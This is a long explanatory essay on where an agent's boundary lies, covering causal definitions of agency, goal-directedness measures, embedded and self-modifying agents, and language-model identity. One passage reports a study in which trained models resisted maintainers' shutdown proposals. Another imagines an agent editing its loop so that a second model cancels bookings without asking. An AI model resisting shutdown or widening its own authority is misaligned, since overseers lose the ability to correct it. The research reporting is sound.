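The mouse's model has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs, seven of which have arrows. Trying different settings matters because the ice doesn't affect the best policy when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The only terminal arrow runs from Ũ to D̃, so Algorithm 2 labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, and assigns D and U to one agent. In a model where X affects Y, Y affects Z and no mechanism responds to another, the algorithm finds no agents.

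The method can also attribute several decisions to one agent. In another example from the paper, a learning system makes two decisions in a row, and a human can override either of them. Terminal arrows run from the mechanism of a single utility to the policies for both decisions, so Algorithm 2 assigns both to the same agent.

In a discussion of the paper, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but the number of settings to try for each pair can grow much faster. He suggested that modellers could merge variables when the running time is too long. He expected that merging would preserve the answer to whether there is any agent, but might change the number of agents and the labels. He had no results to confirm this.

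### When the labels are guaranteed to be correct

Theorem 1 states that the two algorithms together recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents if the real system satisfies five assumptions:

- **Separate agents.** Suppose we link each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, other than through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected group then contains all of one agent's decisions and utilities, at least one of each, and nothing belonging to another agent.
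- **Optimal choice.** Whatever the experimenters do to the mechanisms, every agent chooses the best policy for its own utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
- **Consistent ties.** An agent with several equally good policies always chooses the one that comes first in a fixed order.
- **Nothing else adapts in this way.** Terminal arrows go only into the mechanisms of decisions.
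- **Flexible experiments.** The experimenters can make each variable any deterministic function of its direct causes.

The mouse example illustrates part of the proof. After the experimenters remove the ice, an optimal mouse goes right if they always put the cheese on the right, and left if they always put it on the left. This change in policy reveals the arrow from Ũ to D̃. If they then carry the mouse to a square regardless of its choice, all its policies are equally good. Because it breaks ties consistently, it chooses the same policy wherever the cheese is, so the arrow is terminal.

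Real mice don't always make the best choice, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. Kenton and colleagues show that Algorithm 2 can still find an agent's decisions under weaker conditions. The model has to include something the agent wants, or a step on the way to it, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenters also have to be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But without the full assumptions, the algorithm may label other variables as decisions too. The theorem avoids such false positives partly by assuming that only decisions adapt in the relevant way, and a sceptic about the definition would want an argument for that assumption.

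### What this adds about the boundary

A group of decisions and utilities is not a list of an agent's parts. The mouse's group includes U, which represents whether the mouse gets the cheese, because the mouse's policy is adapted to U. The group leaves out the position of the mouse's body, even though the body is part of the mouse. The model has no variables for the mouse's legs, whiskers or brain, so we can't use it to determine whether they fall inside the agent's boundary.

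When a person turns on a lamp by way of a nerve, a hand and a switch, the definition does help identify where her action begins, which channel capacity and Markov blankets could not do. Suppose someone rewires the lamp so that the "on" position turns it off, and tells her. She will send a different nerve signal when she wants light, but her hand will still follow the nerve in the same way, and the switch will still follow her hand. Only the rule for the nerve signal adapts, so the nerve signal is the decision. A cane is like a hand in this respect, because neither changes how it follows its user when the consequences change.

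This also limits the shrinking argument, which moves the boundary inward to exclude anything that could fail. A stroke could interrupt the nerve signal, but that possibility doesn't affect whether the rule for the signal adapts. We might still have to move the boundary further inward, since a more detailed model could show that the adaptation happens in an earlier variable that the first model left out.

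Grouping variables by their utilities can also join things that we would normally keep apart. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a human and shares her utility. She knows her own preferences, but the robot has to infer them from her actions. Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to one agent, even though they have different bodies and different information. This case violates the assumption of separate agents, and Kenton and colleagues hope that a better grouping rule will distinguish the two. Conversely, the algorithm would count a person as two agents if she made two decisions that served unrelated utilities, because this kind of experiment could not show that one agent makes both.

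The algorithm can also miss an agent whose decision affects its goal only through somebody else's policy. For example, a diner might tip generously so that waiters will serve her well. She tips after the meal, so the tip itself can't improve it, but her policy of tipping can because the waiters know about it. In a case with this structure, Algorithm 2 labels both the decision and the utility it serves as chance variables.

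### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone replaces the heater in the heated room with a device that looks the same but removes three degrees an hour instead of adding three. The room still loses one degree an hour on its own. With a target of 20 degrees and a temperature of 18, the thermostat switches the device on, and the room drops to 14 degrees after one hour and 10 after two. The thermostat never reverses its rule, so by itself it is not an agent under this definition.

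If the thermostat's designers had known what it would do, they would have written a different rule, so the thermostat and the process that created it do pass the test as one system. A reinforcement learning system is similar, in that the training process adapts but the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it reflects an important insight, that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This explains the difference between the thermostat and an ordinary room, whose heat loss nobody chose for its effect on the heater. But if a builder chose the insulation to save on heating, the room's heat loss also depends on its consequences, and the room together with its builder passes the test.

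Including the designers also gives the agent an odd boundary. The combined agent might consist of engineers in one city and a thermostat in another, and the engineers may have died years ago. Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, pointed out that most people think of agents as physical systems. He conceded that one can define a physical object that stretches over time and includes both the thermostat and its making, but said most readers would find that very unintuitive.

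### Reflexes, ants and proper agents

Ryan Carey raised a harder problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post. The definition works well if someone has already divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But to apply it to a physical system, he argued, we need to know what counts as a policy and whether anything that shapes the policy represents the effects of the agent's actions. An action can't affect the policy that produced it, so the policy can respond only to something that stands in for the action's effects, such as a belief about them.

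Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition makes it clearer how hard it is to identify agents, but does not give a full procedure for identifying them.

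Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that spinal reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. They therefore reflect "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer about the ant. But he also wanted to distinguish "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, from systems that only inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not quite. Everitt described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

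His reply explains why a reflex looks purposeful, but it also attributes the decision to evolution instead of the person. When a person's hand jerks back from a hot stove, her own nerves and muscles carry out a rule that evolution adapted in her ancestors. Her heart and liver also follow rules that mostly came from evolution, and an electronic pacemaker follows rules that mostly came from engineers and a cardiologist. The idea also applies very widely. Some hares grow a white coat in winter, and they would have evolved a different one in a world without snow, so the coat would be a decision by evolution too.

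The notion of a proper agent avoids these results, but we can use it only if we already know where the agent ends. Suppose a program adjusts a thermostat's rule after complaints. If the program runs on a chip inside the case, we would probably say that the thermostat adapts by itself. If it runs on an engineer's computer and sends the new rule by radio, we might say that the thermostat inherits its agency from the engineer's equipment. The pattern of adaptation is the same in both cases, so we need another way to decide whether the program is part of the thermostat.

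### Which variables are mechanisms?

Carey's worry about dividing the variables is the most serious objection to the definition. MacDermott, who helped write the definition, and his colleagues develop this objection with the example of a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right. If we treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and name no mechanisms, the algorithms find no agent. If we treat it as a mechanism variable instead, they find one, even though the mouse behaves identically in both models.

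Leventov objects that nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the two kinds of variable, since object-level variables are simply the ones a modeller puts in the object-level graph. His example, from the paper itself, is a system that recommends content to a user. The system tries to maximise predicted clicks, based on a model of the user's opinions before she sees its recommendations. Everitt and other colleagues had argued earlier that such a system has no incentive to change her opinions, because the predictions don't depend on what she thinks afterwards.

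Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers trained the predictor on past users' clicks, how users react to recommendations shapes the predictor, which shapes the recommender's policy. The object-level graph is the same either way, and only the arrows between mechanisms differ. Leventov thinks the model of the user's opinions is clearly also a mechanism variable, but the paper places it at the object level.

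Another of his objections concerns speed. The mouse learns only between days, so its policy stays the same during any one day, but people can change their policy after a single event. Someone who slips on a wet step may walk differently for the rest of the staircase, in which case an object-level variable has influenced a mechanism. Other people may expect this change and plan around it.

Leventov also argues that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and we know it only through its effects. He suggests treating mechanism variables as beliefs, with arrows running from what happens to the beliefs. The mouse forms its beliefs about the ice by slipping on it, but the slipperiness and the mouse's belief about it are different variables. An experimenter can spread sand on the ice and change the slipperiness before the belief changes. The objection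 is stronger for variables such as a person's preferences, which nobody can set directly. Kenton and colleagues themselves require that it be clear how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms.

Everitt agreed with Carey that the method relies on a division of the variables, and pointed to Appendix B of the paper, which shows how the division can arise from a repeated game. The appendix describes a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. X is the chosen arm and U is the reward.

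Suppose there are two arms, A and B. A pays 80% of the time and B pays 20% of the time. The program chooses at random in round 1. In round 2 it repeats an arm that paid and abandons one that didn't. It will therefore choose A in round 2 with probability

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8

The first term covers starting with A and winning, and the second covers starting with B and losing. If we swap the arms' chances before round 1, the figure falls to 0.2, but swapping them after the program has chosen in round 2 does not change its choice.

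The appendix gets from the repeated game to a mechanised model in three steps:

1. Give each variable in each round a mechanism variable. The policy in round 2 depends on the arm and the reward in round 1.
2. Leave the arm and the reward from round 1 out of the graph. The influence that the payment chances in round 1 had on the later policy through them becomes a direct arrow between mechanisms.
3. Merge the two rounds' mechanisms. Measuring a merged mechanism means measuring it in round 2, and intervening on it means setting it in both rounds.

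The result has one arrow from the mechanism of the reward to the policy. Because this arrow is terminal, Algorithm 2 labels the choice of arm a decision and the reward its utility.

This answer works well for systems that face the same situation many times, because the mechanisms are what carries over from one round to the next. But someone still has to decide how long a round lasts. If a person slips in the morning and walks carefully in the afternoon, her policy changed between rounds if a round lasts an hour, but within a round if it lasts a day. Many decisions also happen only once. For these, experimenters can sometimes tell a person how the consequences have changed and see what she does, but they can't do this with a mouse.

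Everitt thinks the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, and that it hardly matters whether anyone can run the algorithms in practice. This weakens the objection that the algorithms take too many resources to run, but it doesn't answer MacDermott and colleagues, whose two models of the mouse give different results even with unlimited resources for experiments.

### Measuring goal-directedness without mechanisms

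MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem because their measure of goal-directedness needs only an ordinary causal model with a specified decision and target. The utility is a hypothesis about the system, not one of its variables.

Their prediction for a single decision is a policy that is as random as its average utility allows. Its probability of choosing d after observing s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

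Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β represents how reliably the policy chooses well. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. If n is the number of options, the score for goal-directedness is

max over β of E[log₂ π_β(D | S) − log₂(1/n)]

The average is over what the system actually observes and does. For a system that makes several decisions, these terms are summed over all the decisions.

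For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, if getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best prediction comes from β = ln 2, or about 0.69, because the policy then also chooses the cheese 80% of the time. The score works out as before:

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always runs to it, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead. When the utility is unknown, they search for the one that gives the highest score.

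They tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a grid of 4 by 10 squares. Each agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. Three times in ten, wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, the agents acted at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise took the best action. As this share rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. (These scores use natural logarithms.) When the utility was unknown, the score fell from 26.1 to 0.09. An agent that acts mostly at random therefore does not appear to be pursuing any goal.

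The other experiment used optimal agents and widened the goal from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with the utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the true reward does fall overall, though it rises slightly at the end. The other score stays high because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so it appears to want only those.

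With one goal square, the score for an unknown utility is lower than the score for the true reward. A complete search should have scored at least as high, since it could have chosen the true reward or something very close to it. The method guarantees only a lower limit, and here it seems to have missed the best answer. The experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for larger systems.

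A measure that leaves out mechanisms does not test what a system would do if its actions had other effects. In the heated room with a target of 20 degrees, the thermostat always makes the choice that leaves the temperature closer to the target an hour later. It therefore gets the full 1 bit for each choice, without any help from its designers, even though it would not adapt to a heater that cools. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone observes the system. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far.

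The measure is also less informative about what an agent wants for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, and has no other statistical connection with it, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. An agent that appears to aim at something next week must therefore also appear to aim at something tomorrow, so researchers don't have to wait a week for evidence. But unlike the terminal arrows, the score can't show that the mouse on the ice wants the cheese rather than just the right-hand square.

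The measure also does not single out the nerve when a person turns on a lamp. Suppose she wants the lamp on when it is dark and off when it is light, dark and light are equally likely, and every link is reliable. We can treat the nerve signal, the hand or the switch as the decision, and the match between lamp and darkness as the target. Each of the three scores 1 bit. If her hand slips a quarter of the time, the hand's score drops to 0.19 bits, but the nerve and the switch still score 1 bit.

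## Whether learned parameters and code are parts of the agent

A nerve, a hand and a switch are separate objects in known places, but much of a machine-learning agent consists of numbers and text, which engineers can copy, edit while the agent runs and share between machines. The thermostat that learned from complaints had one such number, w. A modern agent may have billions of these numbers, along with several kinds of memory.

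### What a machine-learning agent consists of

Consider an agent that books train tickets for a company's staff. At its core is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes how such a model becomes an agent. A prompt tells the model what it is and what to do. After each step the system adds the output to the text so far, sometimes with notes from a database, and treats the next output as an action. The ticket agent then has nine components:

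- program code, which specifies how to combine an input with the parameters
- parameters, which engineers froze after training
- working memory, which is the text of the present conversation and the intermediate results computed from it
- stored data, such as a timetable
- the training procedure that produced the parameters
- hardware
- the prompt, which the company wrote
- memory files, in which the agent leaves notes for later conversations
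- a loop program, which runs the model repeatedly and passes its outputs to tools such as a booking site

The table applies the three ways of drawing an agent's boundary. Under the limit of control, a component is inside if the running agent can set it to any value. Under statistical independence, it is inside if it exchanges information with the outside only through the agent's inputs and outputs. Under adaptation, it is inside if it changes, or changes other components, because the effects of the agent's actions have changed.

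| Component | Limit of control | Statistical independence | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Outside, unless the agent can rewrite it | Either side, while it never changes | Outside |
| Parameters | Outside | Either side, once frozen | Inside during training, outside once frozen |
| Working memory | Partly inside, since the agent writes its own words but not the user's | Inside, if the blanket includes past inputs | Inside |
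| Stored timetable | Outside | Outside, because the railway updates it directly | Outside |
| Training procedure | Outside | Outside, because it uses data that the running agent never receives | Inside |
| Hardware | Outside | Outside, because heat and power cuts reach it directly | Outside |
| Prompt | Outside | On the boundary, as an input | Outside, unless the company revises it after seeing results |
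| Memory files | Inside | Inside, if nobody else edits them | Inside, if the agent notes what worked |
| Loop program | Outside | On the boundary, because it carries signals both ways | Outside |

The verdicts based on control are the least plausible. They exclude the parameters from the agent, even though the parameters hold nearly everything it has learned, and they would include a colleague's calendar if the agent had full rights to edit it. Sutton and Barto would reject this, because they define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the parameters do much of the deciding. The parameters are like a person's motor cortex, which does some of the controlling even though she doesn't control it.

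Statistical independence has trouble determining whether anything frozen is inside or outside the agent. A constant gives no information about anything else, so the formula for a Markov blanket holds whichever side we put it on. If we instead treat the parameters as uncertain, since training might have turned out differently, they carry information about the world that did not arrive through the present conversation, such as which stations were busy last year. The current inputs and outputs then no longer separate the parameters from the outside.

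*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which an agent has an exact boundary even though the environment computes the agent. One of its example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own present colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict a block of cells one step ahead, we need to know the block and the ring of cells around it, and for two steps the ring must be two cells thick.

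An agent in such a world has input cells, output cells and internal cells, and Lewandowski and colleagues compare the internal cells to parameters. They prove that the agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting on an environment it only partly observes, if for some number of steps the cells we need to know besides the internal ones are exactly the input cells. For the ticket agent, this condition would mean that nothing alters its parameters or memory except through its inputs. An engineer who edits the parameters directly breaks the condition, and so does a faulty memory chip.

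### Frozen policies that adapt

Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the frozen policy that it produces.

Language models are a test case for this verdict because they can change their behaviour while their parameters stay the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, calls this contextual adaptation. The paper contrasts this with parametric adaptation, as when a robotic gripper updates its parameters after dropping something, and with reflective adaptation, in which people can also revise how they learn.

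Suppose a language-model agent replaces the thermostat in the heated room, and someone swaps the heater for the device that cools. The agent turns the device on, as the thermostat would, and in an hour the room drops from 18 degrees to 14. The thermostat would then leave the device on, but the agent can read in its record that the temperature fell while the device was on. If it then turns the device off, the room cools only to 13, and the agent has adapted without any change to its parameters. If we deleted the record of the first hour, the agent would presumably turn the device on again, so the adaptation depends on its working memory as well as its parameters.

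This policy is frozen if we count the entire record as its input, because the parameters already determined what the agent would do after seeing a heater cool a room. But if we count only the current temperature as its input, the policy reversed between the first hour and the second.

The bandit program in Kenton and colleagues' appendix raises the same choice. Its instruction never changes, yet their algorithms find an agent. Any learning program with fixed code is a fixed rule if we count everything it has observed as its input. So fixed parameters alone can't disqualify a system. It matters more whether something the system carries from one round to the next responds to consequences.

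Whether the agent in the heated room passes then depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is an hour, the record carries over and the agent passes. If a round is a whole conversation and the system erases the record afterwards, the agent makes the same mistake at the start of every round and fails. With a memory file containing the note "the heater cools", it would pass on either timescale.

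Training still explains why the model can learn from a record, much as evolution explains why people can learn. By the standard Everitt applied to people, a frozen model would be a proper agent to the extent that it copes with changes that training did not prepare it for.

### The policy and the file that stores it

In his comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary, Leventov pointed out that "learnt policy" can mean either an abstract description of behaviour or a physical encoding of that description on a storage device. He thought neither was intuitively an agent, and preferred to use "agent" for a physical object that acts according to the policy.

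Two copies running at once show why the distinction matters. Suppose one copy of the ticket agent books for the company's Leeds office and another, with the same parameters, books for its Paris office.

If the agent is the abstract function, there is one agent, because both copies compute the same function. But a function can't buy a ticket, and it doesn't change when the Leeds copy learns that a line is closed. If the agent is the encoding, there are two agents when each machine stores its own file and one when both machines read the same disk. Moving the files to a shared disk would then merge two agents into one without affecting any bookings. Leventov's preferred use gives two agents, each with its own working memory and bookings, if each copy has its own machine.

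If we draw the boundary at the limit of control, the copies are also separate agents, because neither can set the other's outputs. Adaptation during use separates them too. If the Leeds booking site starts charging for cancellations and only the Leeds copy receives that information, only that copy will book differently. But retraining the shared parameters would change both copies, so if we count the training procedure as part of the agent, the copies are one agent that acts in two places.

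The copies are harder to separate by statistical independence. They respond alike to the same request, so someone who is uncertain about the parameters can learn about one copy by watching the other. This dependence comes from their common origin, since neither copy sends the other a signal. It also tempts Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy to think that she controls every robot that runs her program.

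### Code that the agent can rewrite

Code that an agent can rewrite helps make the agent's choices and is also something the agent chooses. Suppose the ticket agent can edit its loop program. On Monday it adds a step in which a second model checks each booking. On Friday it lets the second model cancel bookings without asking. A boundary that fitted the agent before these edits would leave out the second model, which now decides on cancellations.

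Kenton and colleagues' models cannot represent such an edit within a single round, because they contain no arrows from an action to a policy. Dividing the week into rounds solves this only if every edit happens between rounds.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, follow the problem to its limit by removing the separation between agent and environment in stages:

1. **Self-modification.** At each step t, the policy πₜ outputs an action and the policy πₜ₊₁ that will replace it. The agent still runs outside the environment, with a fixed allowance of time and memory.
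2. **Embedding in space.** The agent's code and memory are now in the environment. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines the actual one and can overwrite any part of it. Separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can write directly into the agent's memory.
3. **Embedding in space and time.** The environment also computes the agent, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides.

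At the last stage, the value of a history is

V(π₍<t₎) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₍<t₎) × [γₜ u(π₍₁…t₎) + V(π₍₁…t₎)]

πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t, and the sum runs over all possible contents. ρ is the probability that the environment produces this content given the earlier contents, u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs within a set length.

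In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent starts as a square of cells in the Game of Life. The score at each step is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. If the next three steps have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a program whose heart is certain to survive exactly those steps has a value of 0.7. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good program has to avoid them, and it may drift away from its original cells.

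The formula has no separate term for the agent's choice, because the environment's probabilities cover everything after the first step. Orseau and Ring say that once the agent and environment interact, the boundary between them "may quickly blur or disappear", and that πₜ can be seen as just a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function scores. They leave open which part of the computation defines the agent's identity, suggesting the starting program, the utility function or the weights over time. In their view, only the processes that wrote π₁, such as programmers, make genuine choices, and those processes are part of the environment too.

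*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* grants that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring concede that their model might be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the interaction between agent and environment. Their framework shows that one can evaluate a program without saying where the agent ends, but not that the agent can do without distinguishing itself from its environment.

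Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a reason to think it can't always do so. A self-modifying system that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can fall into what they call the procrastination paradox. At each step it puts off an important task because it concludes that its next version will carry it out. The next version reasons the same way, so the task never gets done.

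### Agency as authority over the controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency by what a system can change about its own controller while it runs. They list four variables: the parameters θ, the choice of controller α, the workflow c that connects the components, and the objective ζ. A system's agency corresponds to the subset of these that the system itself determines during operation. This gives five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it:

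1. All four variables are fixed, as in an ordinary thermostat.
2. The system adapts its parameters.
3. It switches between ready-made controllers, for example by bringing in a planner when it predicts a large error.
4. It rearranges its workflow, for example by adding a component that estimates what its sensors can't measure.
5. It revises its objectives and designs new controllers.

Eslami and Yu distinguish agency from autonomy. A system with a fixed controller that never needs outside help is fully autonomous but has no agency.

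This proposal again treats agency as a set of variables, but the set is better because these four variables determine the agent's policy. They still don't capture adaptation, since a system that changed its own parameters at random would reach level 2 without learning anything from the results.

The treatment of memory is also unclear. Eslami and Yu say that memory and tool outputs influence decisions but are not decision variables. By that definition, a frozen language model that learns from its record has no agency, because none of its four variables changes. But they also place memory and reasoning at level 2.

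The definition also cannot identify the boundary, because we need a boundary to say which changes the system makes itself. When a program adjusts a thermostat's rule after complaints, the thermostat is at level 2 only if we count the program as part of it. This is less of a problem for Eslami and Yu's purpose, which is to find out when such systems remain stable. Adapting parameters and switching controllers may each be safe alone but unstable together, and engineers can check this wherever they draw the boundary.

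### Which part of a language-model system is the agent?

Recent work on language models is mostly about which entity would be the mind, or what the word "I" refers to in a model's output. The candidates are largely the same as for the agent. According to Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, Douglas and colleagues distinguish six: the parameters, the running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and the model within its surrounding system.

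Every conversation with a model uses the same parameters, and the model's abilities and tendencies come largely from them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections by the philosopher David Chalmers to choosing the model, understood as the abstract function that the parameters define. The function need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it. These objections apply more to the function than to a machine running it.

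A particular machine has a definite location and does change, but one machine doesn't correspond to one conversation. Successive messages in a conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can process several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

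The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the parameters connect one step of such a conversation to the next, which he thinks is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also passes forward internal results from earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the word after the first hundred draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to these results, each carrying 128 numbers. A defender of Birch could answer that a server can discard the results and rebuild them from the transcript and the parameters. The number of links shows how much the model uses earlier text, but it doesn't by itself show that anything beyond the transcript has to persist.

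**The conversation thread.** When a service switches models in the middle of a conversation, as some do, the virtual instance ends, although the user may not notice. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory. A thread can survive a change of model because the next model takes over the context. This view fits the ticket agent well if what matters is who remembers the customer's request, but less well if the new model would handle the request quite differently.

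The same parameters can support more than one character. *The Pando Problem* imagines a sneaky character called Fraud alongside Claude, Anthropic's helpful assistant. If we identify agents by their aims, it seems wrong to count these two as one. Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways to identify agents by character. Each stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to one character could count as an agent, or all stretches with the same character, across conversations, could together count as one. Both options depend on characters having fairly distinct and stable counterparts inside the network, and Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for this preliminary.

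Loi explains why a recognisable character may not be enough. Listeners can identify a guitarist's style in a solo they have never heard, but another guitarist can play in the same style. Likewise, a different model could respond just as Claude does, and Claude can follow an instruction to respond quite differently.

An agent's assigned character can also be fragile. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments that removed the character from the agent's standing instructions. Rich earlier conversation sometimes sustained the character for a while, but in one case the agent reverted to the model's default identity on the second turn after the removal, despite 15 turns before it. Some agents kept responding appropriately while identifying themselves as the underlying model. If the agent were the character, one agent would have replaced another mid-task without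 any visible interruption.

**The model with its tools.** A language model by itself only produces text, so *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes a practical agent as a model with access to tools, which supply both its actions and its observations. The paper places the computers that run everything in the environment. This boundary matches how engineers build and test such systems, but it has the same difficulty as the blind man's cane. For example, the ticket agent uses the booking site all day, but thousands of other customers use it too.

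Asking a model whether its parameters are part of it doesn't settle the question, because training can change what the model identifies with. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to identify with their parameters, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to but expressed no preference about what should happen to it. In test scenarios, a maintainer proposed to end one of these five things. Each version refused proposals to end what it identified with more often than the untrained model did, by 8 to 52 percentage points on average. Resistance to the other proposals mostly fell.

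Hao and Ho also told the models about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. Untrained models said yes less than 1% of the time, compared with 70% for models that identified with their parameters, 80% for those that identified with their goal, and 0% for those that identified with their process. The models that identified with their parameters approved a shutdown 74% of the time if the identical deployment would take over, and 18% if an unrelated one would.

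These answers reflect the training, so they are poor evidence about which candidate is the agent. But they show that a model's view of its own boundary can affect which changes it resists, at least in written scenarios.

### Agency spread over several systems

The search for one candidate assumes that everything an agent needs is found in one place. These needs include goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. People already divide these among themselves. A doctor treating an unconscious patient supplies the awareness, the plan and the means, but tries to serve the patient's goals. Someone who follows a consultant's plan uses her own goals and means but relies on the consultant for the planning.

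In the ticket agent, the company's prompt contains the goal, a timetable and the staff's messages supply awareness, the model plans, and a booking site provides the means. The company could replace the model with a competitor's, or keep the model and give it a different goal. The parts may not separate this cleanly in practice, because a model that is good at planning may have aims of its own. But if they do, the agent may be the whole system rather than any one part.

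Drawing the boundary around all the parts avoids having to choose between them, but it is hard to know where to stop. If the ticket agent pays a courier to deliver paper tickets, the courier supplies some of its means to act. A boundary around everything that contributes to its agency would include the courier, although she has her own goals and may be working for other customers that day.

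## Whether an actor-critic system has an exact boundary

It is hard to list everything that contributes to a ticket agent's work, but an actor-critic system can be written in about a dozen lines of code. Its actor chooses actions, its critic estimates how much reward will follow, and we can inspect every step by which one affects the other. If knowing everything about how a system works were enough to determine an exact boundary, an actor-critic system would have one.

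### The one-step algorithm

Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis, analyses the one-step actor-critic algorithm from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The actor's parameters, θ, determine π(A | S, θ), the probability of choosing action A in state S. The critic's parameters, w, determine v̂(S, w), an estimate of the total future reward from S. After each action the system receives a reward R and reaches a new state S′, and the program makes three updates:

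1. The error: δ = R + γ v̂(S′, w) − v̂(S, w)
2. The critic: w ← w + α_w × δ × ∇v̂(S, w)
3. The actor: θ ← θ + α_θ × I × δ × ∇ln π(A | S, θ)

The α terms are step sizes, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The gradient, ∇, shows how to change the parameters to raise the quantity that follows it. I starts each episode at 1, and the program multiplies it by γ after every step. The estimated value of S′ is 0 if S′ ends the episode.

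A positive error means things went better than the critic estimated, so the program raises the estimate and makes the action more likely. A negative error has the opposite effects.

Suppose the actor can go left or right from a single starting state and has a number, called a preference, for each action. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its preference. Both preferences start at 0, so the actions are equally likely. The critic's estimate for the starting state is also 0, and both step sizes are 0.1. The actor goes left, the system receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends:

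1. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.
2. The critic's estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
3. The gradient is 0.5 for the left preference and −0.5 for the right one, so the preferences become 0.05 and −0.05. The probability of going left rises to about 0.525.

If the actor goes left again in the next episode and earns another reward of 1, the error is only 0.9, and the probability of going left rises to about 0.546. If it goes right and earns nothing, the error is −0.1, and going right becomes less likely. In the first episode, a reward of 0 would have changed nothing, because the critic's estimate was still 0.

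The critic therefore provides a standard of comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same reward, say 5, can be very good when a network is congested and very poor when conditions are easy. The algorithm uses the same error to update both the actor and the critic, as *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) also describes. But this algorithm's critic estimates only how good a state is, not how good each action is.

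### Inside the organism but outside the agent

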